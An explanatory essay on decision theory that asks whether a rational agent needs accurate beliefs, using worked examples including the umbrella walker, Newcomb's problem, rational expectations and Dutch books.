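# Optimal and Rational Decision Makers: Must an Agent's Beliefs Be Accurate?

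## Beliefs, preferences and decision rules

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The agent may be a person, a company or a machine. It needs beliefs about the world, preferences over outcomes, and a rule for choosing an act based on both. Most of the field rests on the idea that an agent chooses well when it weights how much each possible outcome matters by how likely it is.

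An agent can do all this weighing correctly and still choose badly because the probabilities it started from were wrong. Some writers call such an agent "optimal" and reserve "rational" for agents whose beliefs also pass some test, while others swap the two terms. The substantive question is whether rationality requires accurate beliefs or only good use of whatever beliefs an agent has. The answer matters most when theorists compare two decision rules, since one may do better only because the agent using it started with more accurate beliefs.

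### The parts of a decision maker

Expected utility theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides it into three components. A probability function gives every possible event a number between 0 and 1, which usually represents the agent's credence, or how strongly the agent believes the event will happen. A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. These preferences need not be selfish. A decision rule is the formula that uses the agent's beliefs and preferences to rank acts.

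A companion entry of the same name, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, on expected utility itself, has a simple example. A walker wonders whether to take an umbrella. She thinks rain is 60% likely. Carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her in any weather, since she stays dry but has her hands full. Getting wet is worth 0, and a dry walk with free hands is worth 10. She multiplies each utility by its probability and adds up:

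- Take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5
- Leave it at home: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she takes the umbrella. A change to her beliefs, her preferences or her decision rule can reverse the result. If she thought rain only 30% likely, leaving the umbrella would score higher, at 7; the two acts score the same when the chance of rain is 50%. If she kept her 60% but rated the outcomes at 2 for wet, 4 for dry with an umbrella and 8 for dry without, leaving it would score 4.4 against 4 for taking it. She would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the size of the gaps between utilities matters as well as their order. Under a more cautious rule, which picks the act with the least bad worst case, she would carry the umbrella however unlikely she thought rain was.

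Now suppose that it rains on 30% of days like this one, but the walker believes the chance is 60%. By her numbers, the expected payoff is 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it, so she takes it. The *true expected payoff*, the average computed with the actual probabilities, is 5 for taking it and 7 for leaving it. Her arithmetic is correct, but she gives up an average of 2 units per walk. She is *optimal by her own beliefs*, meaning that she picks the act her decision rule ranks first given her beliefs and preferences, whether or not those beliefs are true.

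The formula leaves open which probabilities should go into it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists often use the agent's degrees of belief, but they could also use objective chances, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. This choice determines whether the formula evaluates how well the walker chose given her own beliefs about the weather, given the real odds, or given her evidence. Most theorists who want an account of choice alone accept the agent's beliefs without assessing them. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes the result as a "minimal account of rationality", one that sets aside which beliefs are reasonable in the situation.

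A decision rule also doesn't fully describe how an agent decides. The textbook chapter *Bounded Rationality* points out that the principle of maximizing expected utility specifies which acts to choose, but not the inner process that leads to them. Someone who brushes her teeth out of habit may satisfy the principle without computing anything. An agent's *decision procedure* is the whole process it runs, including how it forms its beliefs. Two walkers can share a decision rule but differ in procedure if one reads the forecast and the other predicts rain from an ache in her knee.

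### The man who thinks his petrol is gin

*Internal and External Reasons* (Williams, 1979) contains an example that philosophers often use of a sensible choice based on a false belief. A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the stuff in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. Bernard Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

Williams held that a desire gives a man no reason to act when only a false belief connects the act to the desire. It is very odd to tell the man that he has a reason to drink petrol, and more natural to say that he only thinks he has one. Williams considered saying that the man does have a reason, because if he drinks, his desire and belief explain his action in the same way that reasons explain any action, even though the belief is false. He decided against this because it would make reasons a matter of explanation only and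 cut them off from the agent's rationality. The drinker is still, in Williams's phrase, acting rationally "relative to his false belief".

That qualification covers several different things one might want to know about the man.

Suppose the man assigns a utility of 10 to drinking a gin and tonic, 0 to going without, and −1,000 to drinking a mouthful of petrol. If he is 99.9% sure the glass holds gin, drinking has an expected utility of 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 8.99, so he should drink. If he is only 98% sure, the expected utility is −10.2, so he should not. If he drinks anyway, he has chosen badly by his own beliefs, even if the glass turns out to hold gin.

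Beliefs are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability: no probability is below zero, the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who assigns 0.75 to a claim and 0.30 to its denial. If he is willing to bet in line with his beliefs, he will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he spends $105 to get $100 and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. (Not everyone is willing to bet this way, and the entry mentions people who hate the anxiety of it.) Incoherence also makes his choice harder to judge, because weights that add up to 1.05 don't give an average. Coherence is a weak requirement,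 however, since a man who gives probability 1 to his petrol being gin and 0 to every alternative meets it.

*Does his evidence support his beliefs?* Suppose the man falsely believes that his drink is gin. He has good grounds for this belief if the barman poured the drink from a bottle with a gin label, but not if the man found it in an unmarked can at the back of a garage and ignored the fumes.

*Are they true?* No, and neither his good arithmetic nor the barman's label can change that.

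A few versions of the story show that the answers vary independently. In each, the man wants gin and is coherently certain that he has it.

| What happens | Best act by his beliefs? | Supported by his evidence? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks petrol from a bottle labelled gin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drinks petrol from a reeking garage can | Yes | No | No |
| Drinks gin that somehow got into the garage can | Yes | No | Yes |
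| Pours real gin from a labelled bottle down the sink | No | Yes | Yes |

Two people who disagree about whether the drinker in the top row is rational may agree about every entry in the table but be thinking of different columns.

The best act given an agent's beliefs can differ from the best act given the facts even when none of those beliefs is false. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with the Miners Problem, in which a rescuer must decide which mine shaft to block without knowing which one the miners are in. Given all the facts, the best act is to block the shaft with the miners in it, but given what the rescuer knows, it is arguably to block neither. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that some other act would turn out better, but he can't tell which.

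### Priors and what it takes for a probability to be right

An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it holds before the evidence or deliberation in question. To get from a prior to a new opinion, it uses conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Bayesian epistemology treats beliefs as probabilities. Under its standard learning rule, an agent who gets evidence assigns zero probability to every possibility the evidence excludes and scales up the remaining probabilities by a common factor so that they add up to 1.

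Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the man in the bar starts out thinking that one glass in a thousand holds petrol. He then smells fumes. He estimates that he would smell them 90% of the time over a glass of petrol and 2% of the time over a glass of gin, because there is a garage next door. Out of 100,000 glasses, he expects 90 smelly glasses of petrol and 1,998 smelly glasses of gin. The probability of petrol given the smell is therefore 90 / 2,088, or about 4.3%. He still thinks the glass very likely holds gin, but by the utilities above he should now leave it alone, since drinking it has an expected utility of about −34.

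A more suspicious drinker, who began by thinking that one glass in ten held petrol, would go through the same steps after the same smell and arrive at 83%. Both men are coherent and both learn correctly, but Bayesians have long disagreed about whether both priors were acceptable. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, while objective Bayesians also want it to be free from bias, which means, roughly, that the agent spreads its belief evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to.

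A probability can also be right about the world in more than one way. Unlike a flat belief such as "this is gin", a belief of 0.7 is not simply true or false. The usual way to measure its accuracy is to give the claim the value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and to see, case by case, how close the probability comes to that value. In *Accuracy and Calibration*, Robert Williams and Pettigrew write that if it rains heavily tomorrow, a forecaster's probability of heavy rain was more accurate the higher it was.

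*Calibration* compares probabilities with frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* counts a credence of 0.2 as calibrated if one fifth of the relevantly similar claims are true. Deciding which claims count as similar is notoriously difficult, but for a weather forecaster one can group the days on which she announced the same probability. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the wet days from the dry ones. Her colleague announces 90% on each of the three wet days and 10% on each of the seven dry ones. The colleague is miscalibrated, since it rained on all of her 90% days and none of her 10% days, but each of her forecasts was closer to the truth than the first forecaster's.

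A probability can also match an *objective chance*, a probability that is a fact about the world rather than someone's opinion. If 100 of the 300 balls in an urn are red, the chance of drawing a red one at random is one third, and someone who knows this should believe to degree one third that the ball will be red. David Lewis's Principal Principle generalizes this example. *Accuracy-based arguments for the Principal Principle* (2013) describes it as the norm that people should defer to the objective chances when they set their credences.

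A fair coin shows how these standards differ. Someone who gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss matches the chance exactly. If 520 of 1,000 tosses land heads, she is slightly off the actual frequency. On each single toss, her 0.5 is halfway between the truth and its opposite, and someone who was certain of heads for no good reason was more accurate if the coin landed heads. So a demand that an agent's beliefs be "accurate" is incomplete until one says whether the standard is the truth, the frequencies or the chances.

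### Newcomb's problem and two ways to weigh a state

The walker's umbrella neither causes the rain nor gives her any evidence about it. In such cases, it makes no difference which of the two main decision rules an agent uses. Both rules multiply U(a, s), the utility of doing an act *a* in a state *s* of the world, by a probability and add up the results over all the states, but they define that probability differently.

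*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility conditional on performing them:

EDT value of *a* = sum over states *s* of P(s | a) × U(a, s)

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) ranks acts by the expected utility they would cause. When the act does not cause the state, this comes to:

CDT value of *a* = sum over states *s* of P(s) × U(a, s)

The proviso about causes is needed for cases like one in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, where a student is deciding whether to study. Whether she passes or fails, she would enjoy herself more if she didn't study, so with a fixed probability of passing she would never study. But studying raises her probability of passing, say from 0.2 to 0.9. With the chapter's utilities, EDT then gives studying an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Causal theorists also think she should study, but they get this result by choosing states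 that the act does not cause. In Lewis's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, each state is a complete hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. Expected utility can then be calculated with the same state probabilities for every act.

The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which the two rules recommend different choices, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state it as follows in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose similar predictions have been correct 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put $1,000,000 in box B if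 and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars, and read the predictor's record as meaning that the agent gives a 99% probability to a correct prediction whichever act it performs. The EDT sums are then:

- Box B only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
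- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

An agent that follows EDT takes one box, and it would do so with a far worse predictor, since anything better than 50.05% is enough at these stakes. (The conditional probabilities in the sum presuppose that the agent gives some probability above zero to each of its own possible choices.)

For CDT, let *x* be the agent's probability that box B is full. Its choice does not cause the box to be full or empty, so *x* stays the same in both sums:

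- Box B only: 1,000,000 × *x*
- Both boxes: 1,000,000 × *x* + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking box B alone, whatever *x* is, so an agent that follows CDT takes both. The rules disagree because choosing box B alone is strong evidence that the box is full. The weights in EDT include that evidence, but those in CDT don't, because the agent's choice can't change whether the million is in the box.

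## What the words "optimal" and "rational" say about an agent's beliefs

Writers disagree about what to call the walker who chooses well based on a mistaken forecast, and some don't distinguish "optimal" from "rational". *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), for instance, describes the field as concerned with making "optimal" or "rational" choices and treats the two words as near synonyms.

### Optimal relative to a prior

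"Optimal" is preferable to "rational" because "rational" tends to sound like praise for the whole agent. A listener who hears that the walker is rational may assume that her forecast was sensible, not just her arithmetic. It is more natural to qualify "optimal" by adding "given this prior and these utilities."

Statisticians already have a term that works this way. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* (2023) defines a decision rule T* as *Bayes-optimal* if, for every measurement *m* and every other rule T,

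E[L(x, T*(m))] ≤ E[L(x, T(m))]

Here *x* is the quantity to be estimated, T(m) is the estimate the rule gives after the measurement, and L is the loss, a penalty for being wrong. E is the expected value. Computing it requires a probability for each value of *x*, which comes from a prior and from beliefs about how *x* produces measurements. Changing the prior or the penalty may change which rule is Bayes-optimal.

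The definition doesn't specify whose beliefs to use. Perception researchers often use the true ones. According to *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019), the claim that human perception is optimal usually means that people perform as well as theoretically possible given the noise in their senses. Much of the evidence comes from tasks in which people combine two cues, such as sight and touch, to judge the height of an object. The best strategy is to average the cues, giving more weight to the more reliable one.

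Suppose a woman judges an object's height by sight and touch, with no other information about it. Her eyes are typically off by 1 cm and her hands by 2 cm, and the errors are independent. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared errors, so sight gets 80% and touch 20%. If the object looks 10 cm tall and feels 12 cm tall, she should estimate 10.4 cm, with a typical error of about 0.9 cm. If she wrongly believes that her hands are as good as her eyes, she will weight the two equally and estimate 11 cm. Her typical error is then about 1.1 cm, so she would do better to use sight alone. Her estimate is Bayes-optimal under her own model of her senses, but not under the true one. *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports* (2018) uses the term "model mismatch" for this combination of optimal inference and suboptimal behaviour.

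In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) give the most explicit argument for tying "optimal" to the agent's beliefs. Their framework is active inference, a theory that treats both perception and action as Bayesian inference. They define optimal inference relative to the agent's *generative model*, meaning its prior together with its beliefs about how hidden facts produce what it observes. They contrast this with accounts that judge actions against the true structure of the environment.

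They wanted the distinction for psychiatry. A patient may make bad decisions because he reasons incorrectly, or because he reasons correctly from a bad model, and a clinician who only measures how far the patient falls short of the best possible result can't tell which. Their example is a task in which volunteers received an offer of between 9 and 35 pence and decided how long to wait for a better one of 80 pence, at the risk of losing both. The longer they waited, the less likely the better offer became and the more likely they were to lose the first.

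In a simplified version with a single decision, someone offered 20 pence should wait if he thinks the chance of getting 80 pence is above 25%. If he puts the chance at 40%, he expects 32 pence from waiting, so he waits. If the real chance is 10%, he averages 8 pence, 12 less than the offer, even though he reasoned correctly from his estimate.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues estimated the volunteers' beliefs from their choices. Volunteers with more prior confidence that waiting would succeed took the initial offer less often and waited longer. This supports the idea that differences in belief can account for differences in choice. The researchers' claims about addiction are more tentative, since they rest on simulations whose predictions were still being tested.

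Related work uses similar wording. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014) says active inference assumes that people optimize their picture of the world, and that this does not mean assuming "perfect or rational behaviour". *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (2023) uses the phrase "Bayes Optimal Pathology" for harmful behaviour that follows from sound inference and a poor prior. *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance* (2025) calls observers with incomplete or incorrect beliefs "imperfectly optimal". This usage isn't standard even in this literature, and a philosopher would more likely call the walker "subjectively rational".

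### The opposite usage

Many people would describe the walker the other way round. She was rational to carry the umbrella, since she thought rain likely, but carrying it wasn't optimal, since she would have done better on average without it. In this usage, the man who drinks petrol from a bottle labelled gin acts rationally but far from optimally. An advantage of this usage is that it matches how people talk about bad luck, where a terrible result need not reflect badly on the person who chose.

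How much praise the word "rational" implies depends on what counts as sound from the agent's point of view. *Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (2021) defines a rational agent as an idealized agent who is always coherent, a low standard that even the man who drinks from the reeking garage can would meet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) draws the line differently in *Firewalling the Optimal from the Rational*. He asked members of LessWrong, an online forum for people trying to improve their own reasoning, to keep "rational" for methods of thinking and to use "optimal" for recommendations about what to do. An article that compares the evidence for four diets is about optimal dieting, while one that explains how the sunk cost fallacy makes people finish food they have paid for when they aren't hungry is about rational dieting. He worried that a community devoted to good reasoning might start to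 judge people by whether they shared its favourite conclusions, including those about diets and music.

In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Yudkowsky defines epistemic rationality as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs" and instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values". A coherent agent whose prior keeps it from ever learning the truth would fall short of this definition, because Yudkowsky values probability theory for the accurate beliefs he expects it to produce. But the word "systematically" allows for bad luck. The man in the bar trusted the label on a bottle, which is a good method even though it failed that evening.

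According to the same essay, anyone who says that it is rational for him to believe X, but that the truth is Y, is probably using "rational" in some other sense. This seems to tie rationality more closely to truth. The remark is most convincing when people are talking about their own current beliefs. If I know that the glass holds petrol, my evidence no longer supports believing that it holds gin. But it is not odd to say that someone else had every reason to think it was gin and was wrong.

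Yudkowsky also advises people who mean different things by "rational" to replace it with something more specific. In Newcomb's problem, one of his examples, a person can say that causal decision theory as usually formulated recommends taking both boxes, but that she would rather have a million dollars. Someone who disagrees with her then has to argue about which boxes to take rather than about what "rational" means.

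### Rational expectations

In much of economics, an agent must have accurate beliefs to count as rational. Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, trace this practice to work by John Muth in 1960 and 1961 and Robert Lucas in 1976. They write that nearly all research in macroeconomics since then has assumed *rational expectations*, meaning that people's probabilities match the objective ones. In practice, the objective probabilities are those of the economist's model, so people in the model expect what the model predicts.

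The requirement is easiest to see where beliefs affect the thing they are about. Suppose farmers must decide how much wheat to plant before they know its price. The more they expect to get, the more they plant, and the more they plant, the lower the price:

- Amount planted = expected price
- Actual price = 100 − amount planted + effect of the weather

The weather effect averages zero. If every farmer expects a price of 60, they plant 60 units, and the price averages 40. Each farmer planted the best amount for the price he expected, but they were all wrong about the price. Only an expectation of 50 is right on average, because farmers then plant 50 units and the price averages 50. So in this model, farmers with rational expectations expect 50.

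Farmers with rational expectations may still be wrong about the price in any particular year. A drought could push it to 58 without making their expectations irrational, because their beliefs only have to match the actual chances of different prices. A farmer who expects 60 may choose optimally given his own beliefs, but a model that assumes rational expectations excludes him.

Brunnermeier and Parker report two main arguments for assuming that people's beliefs are accurate. One is that the assumption constrains economists, who could explain almost anything people do if they were free to give them any beliefs. The other is that people have an incentive to be right, since accurate beliefs lead to better choices.

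Most microeconomic models assume only that everyone starts from the same prior, so everyone can share the same mistaken beliefs. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory permits any prior, so two people can look at the same evidence and still disagree. An agent can therefore be rational by Savage's standard even if its expectations do not meet Muth's.

### Two friends who miss each other

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and they have separate terms for choosing well given one's beliefs and for having the right beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben want to meet but can't reach each other. Each goes to the café or the park. Meeting at the café is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at the park is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. (Ana's payoff comes first in each cell.)

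| | Ben goes to the café | Ben goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| Ana goes to the café | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Ana goes to the park | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Ana is 90% sure that Ben will go to the café. She expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from the café and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 from the park, so she goes to the café. Ben is 90% sure that Ana will choose the park. He expects 1.8 from the park and 0.3 from the café, so he goes to the park, and they both get nothing.

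Both choices are *rationalizable*, a term Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce introduced in separate papers in 1984. A choice is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about what the other player will do. That belief may only allow for choices that are themselves best replies to some belief of the same kind, and so on. Ana can reason that Ben will go to the café because he expects her there, and that he expects her there because he thinks she expects him. Ben can reason the same way about the park. Rationalizability does exclude some choices. If Ana could also go to a bus stop, which was worth −1 to her whatever Ben did, no belief could justify going there. Ben then couldn't justify any choice that made sense only if he expected to find her at the bus stop.

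A *Nash equilibrium* also requires each player's choice to be a best reply to what the other player actually does. Meeting at the café is an equilibrium, and so is meeting at the park. In a third equilibrium, each player goes to the café with a probability of 40%. Given those odds, either place is worth 1.2 to the other player (3 × 0.4 or 2 × 0.6), so neither can do better by changing. They miss each other 48% of the time in this equilibrium, even though neither is mistaken about the odds.

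Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger showed in 1995 that if both players in a two-player game know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know what the other believes about their choice, then their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. These conditions are enough to remove the difference between the two concepts in such a game. Ana doesn't know what Ben believes about her choice. If she had known he was 90% sure she would be in the park, she could have worked out that he would go there and joined him.

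"Rational" in their result means only that a player chooses optimally given her own beliefs. The accuracy of those beliefs comes from what the players know about each other, and the word "equilibrium" refers to that accuracy. In some weaker kinds of equilibrium, players can stay wrong indefinitely about things they never observe. So a game theorist can call Ana and Ben perfectly rational, while a macroeconomist would say their expectations are not rational.

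### Beliefs that are optimal because they are false

Brunnermeier and Parker apply "optimal" to the beliefs themselves. The people in their model hold what they call "incorrect but optimal beliefs".

The model starts from the observation that people enjoy looking forward to things. Someone who overestimates her chance of becoming rich is happier today, but she also acts on the overestimate, and her decisions get worse. Optimal expectations are the probabilities that give her the highest average happiness over her life once both effects are counted. In a model with two periods, where she invests in the first and spends the proceeds in the second, this comes to:

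Well-being = ½ × utility she anticipates + ½ × true expected utility

Suppose an investor can put any share of her savings into a venture that has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Let her utility be the natural logarithm of her final savings divided by her initial savings. Ending where she started then has utility 0, and a loss lowers her utility more than an equal gain raises it. If she believes the chance of success is *q*, and *q* is above one half, the best share to invest given that belief is 2*q* − 1.

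| Believed chance of success | Share invested | Utility she anticipates | True expected utility | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 61% | 22% | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 65% | 30% | 0.046 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 82% | 64% | 0.222 | −0.112 | 0.055 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.368 | −0.291 | 0.038 |

Going from an accurate 60% to 61% raises the utility she anticipates by about 0.0043 and lowers her true expected utility by only 0.0002. The loss is small because she starts from the best possible investment, and a slight departure from it makes little difference. Brunnermeier and Parker find the same pattern across the standard economic models they examine, which is why beliefs in their theory lean towards optimism. The best whole-number belief for this investor is 82%, but holding it gives her a lower true expected utility than keeping all her money in the bank would.

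In every row, she invests the share that is optimal given her beliefs. Her expectations are rational in Muth's sense only in the top row. Brunnermeier and Parker use "rational" in both senses. They call beliefs less rational the further they are from the objective probabilities, but they also describe their theory as one of prior beliefs for "Bayesian rational agents".

They do limit the beliefs. The probabilities must be coherent, and nobody can believe that an impossible event is possible. A woman with a lottery ticket can be sure that her number will come up, but she can't expect to win without a ticket. The process that shapes her beliefs is unconscious, so she doesn't know that she is biased and can't correct for it.

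Whether 82% is optimal depends on whether the pleasure of a false hope should count as much as the results. If only the results count, 60% is the best figure in the table. The same question arises in *Wishful Thinking*, another economic model of motivated belief. Its agents interpret information in ways that make their choices look better, so two people with different stakes can read the same news in opposite ways and both grow more confident. They may look irrational from outside, but their beliefs are coherent and they maximize expected utility given those beliefs.

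### Optimal relative to what?

Readers who commented on *Firewalling the Optimal from the Rational* pointed out that "optimal" misleads too. "Optimal dieting" suggests that somebody has found the best diet. One commenter added that, strictly speaking, the word implies an objective function, which measures how good each solution is, and a proof that no other solution is better. Someone who hears that the walker's choice was optimal may well conclude that she was right about the rain.

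A dispute in perception research raises the same problem. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, urged their field to stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and to build detailed models that explain it. Stocker, in *Credo for optimality*, replied that "optimal" by definition means the best possible under given constraints, which can include limits inside the observer, such as how much information the brain can represent. So a claim that behaviour is optimal always needs its constraints specified, and it is clear once they are.

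The reply works for the walker, because "optimal given a 60% chance of rain" can't mislead anyone about the weather. But a researcher who may choose the constraints after seeing the behaviour can make almost any behaviour optimal. Stocker describes a case where people's errors in judging the orientation of lines contradicted the usual Bayesian model's predictions. He and a colleague added the constraint that the brain must use limited resources efficiently, and the errors became optimal. The new constraint did more than rescue the theory. It also led them to a previously unknown relation between people's biases and how finely they can tell orientations apart, and researchers can test that relation separately.

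The same worry applies to priors, and a theorem supports it. *What is value* (2012) cites the complete class theorem, by which any admissible decision rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of a prior and a cost function. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Some writers on active inference state the result more broadly and say that any behaviour is optimal under some prior. That claim is too strong if the person's preferences are fixed. For example, a walker who carries a torn umbrella has her hands full and gets wet anyway. Given her preferences, she would do better to leave it at home in any weather, so no belief about rain could make carrying it optimal.

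Still, the theorem allows a great deal of behaviour to be called optimal. *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* accepts that one can always find priors and utilities that make a behaviour optimal, but argues that some behaviour, such as that caused by dementia, comes from broken inference. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, object to equating "probabilistic" with "rational" or "optimal". Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian models of cognition revisited*, suggest that psychologists can use Bayesian models to describe how people think without claiming that they think well.

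Different pairs of prior and preferences can also lead to the same choice. The walker carries her umbrella if she thinks rain is 60% likely and getting wet is worth 0 to her. She would also carry it if she knew the true chance was 30% but hated the rain, so that getting wet was worth −10. Taking the umbrella would still score 5, and leaving it would score 0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 10 = 4. In this second case, she has made no mistake. An observer who sees only the umbrella can't tell the two cases apart, but could by asking her for a forecast before she leaves or offering her a small bet on the weather.

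## Whether rationality requires accurate beliefs

Everyone agrees that an agent with accurate beliefs will usually do better than an agent without them. Philosophers disagree about whether the second agent is also less rational, and they have given four main answers:

- *Coherentists* require only that beliefs obey the probability axioms.
- *Evidentialists* also require beliefs to fit the agent's evidence.
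- *Knowledge-first* philosophers require beliefs to be knowledge. Nobody can know a falsehood, so this rules out false beliefs.
- *Accuracy-first* philosophers hold that beliefs aim at the truth and that the other requirements serve this aim, though a rational belief may still miss it.

### Coherence and the Dutch book

The case for coherence goes back to Frank Ramsey's *Truth and probability* (1931), which measured the strength of a belief by the bets the believer would accept. Ramsey argued that a bookmaker can make a "book" against anyone whose degrees of belief break the probability axioms. Philosophers now call this a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look fair to the believer but together lose her money whatever happens.

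Suppose Carla is about to draw a ball from an urn. She is 30% sure it will be red, 30% sure it will be green, and 50% sure it will be red or green. No ball is both colours, so the probability axioms require the last figure to be 60%. For each of the three claims there is a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Carla thinks $30, $30 and $50 are fair prices for these tickets and is willing to buy or sell at them.

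1. A bookmaker sells her the red ticket and the green ticket for $30 each. She pays him $60.
2. He buys a red-or-green ticket from her for $50. She is now $10 down.
3. She draws a ball. If it is red or green, she collects $100 on one of her tickets and owes the bookmaker $100 on his. If it is any other colour, no ticket pays.

Carla loses $10 in every case. If she had been 70% sure of red or green, the bookmaker could have reversed each trade and still won $10. If she had been 60% sure, he could not have guaranteed a profit, and the same is true of any coherent set of prices. Every bet at a fair price has an expected value of zero by the believer's own probabilities, so any package of such bets does too. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value.

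The bookmaker only needs to know Carla's prices. He doesn't need to know anything about the urn, which is why the test can't detect mistakes about the urn. Say that every ball in it is blue, and that Dan is certain he will draw a red one. Like the man who is certain that his petrol is gin, he can be perfectly coherent. He will pay $100 for the red ticket and lose it all. But a bookmaker can count on that profit only if he knows what is in the urn, because Dan would break even if the ball were red. (A stricter test would fault Dan for accepting a bet that he might lose and can't win. He could pass that one too, by being 99.9% sure of red and spreading the rest over the other colours.)

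Carla could avoid losing money by refusing to bet, so the argument can't just be about money. Ramsey's 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, treats the probability axioms as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility. On this reading, the sure loss is a symptom of Carla valuing the same prospect differently depending on whether it comes as one ticket or two.

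Ramsey thought reasonable belief required more than coherence. He distinguished a "lesser logic" of consistency from a larger logic, and he judged habits of belief by how well they lead to the truth. If a man takes yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, his best degree of belief that a given one is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. The view that coherence is enough fits Leonard Savage and Bruno de Finetti better. De Finetti, an Italian mathematician, developed the betting argument independently of Ramsey and denied that there were any objective probabilities for an opinion to match. Treating coherence as enough is attractive because nobody has to say which prior is right.

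Subjective Bayesians require only that beliefs be coherent and updated by the standard learning rule. Comesaña, in *A Plea for Falsehoods*, objects that these requirements permit absurd opinions. Suppose a friend tells a woman where he will be tomorrow, and she becomes 99% sure that the moon is made of cheese. She has followed the learning rule if she was already 99% sure of this conditional on her friend's plans. For any coherent opinion, however silly, some prior would have led to it. Subjective Bayesians often reply that people who see the same evidence will tend to agree eventually. Comesaña answers that the theorems behind this reply guarantee agreement only in the limit, so two people may still disagree widely after any finite amount of evidence. The theorems also assume that the two already largely agree about what the evidence would show.

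In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jesse Clifton and a co-author, both AI safety researchers, consider Dutch books alongside other arguments against *dominated* strategies, which are certain to turn out worse than some alternative. These arguments prove that an agent is open to dominated strategies unless it behaves as if it had a prior and a utility function. They don't establish which prior it should have, and the one that fits the agent's behaviour may have nothing to do with what it consciously believes. The agent also doesn't have to calculate with precise probabilities. It could put the chance of rain somewhere between 20% and 60% and still avoid sure losses, provided it chooses its plans by a suitable rule.

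Clifton and a co-author argue that past success cannot settle the choice of a prior on its own, because a good record is a guide to the future only if whatever produced it is still at work. Someone whose gut feelings about people have usually been right has little reason to trust them about the stock market. Her view about where her gut is reliable is also a belief, and if she defends it by its record, she has to ask again whether that record is a guide to the future. Eventually she has to rely on principles that she accepts for some reason other than their performance. Clifton and the co-author give examples including Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, the even spread of belief that objective Bayesians favour.

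### Fit with the evidence

Philosophers call coherence a matter of *structural* rationality, since it concerns only how an agent's attitudes fit together. *Substantive* rationality concerns whether those attitudes fit the agent's reasons, including its evidence. If Dan watched someone fill the urn with blue balls and is still certain that a ball drawn from it will be red, his beliefs are structurally rational but not substantively rational, because they don't fit what he saw.

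John Maynard Keynes gave evidentialists a theory of what it takes for beliefs to fit the evidence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Frank Ramsey* explains, Keynes held that probability is an objective relation between propositions. If he was right, a body of evidence supports a claim to some degree, and anyone with that evidence who believes the claim much more or less strongly has made a mistake. Ramsey denied that people can perceive such relations.

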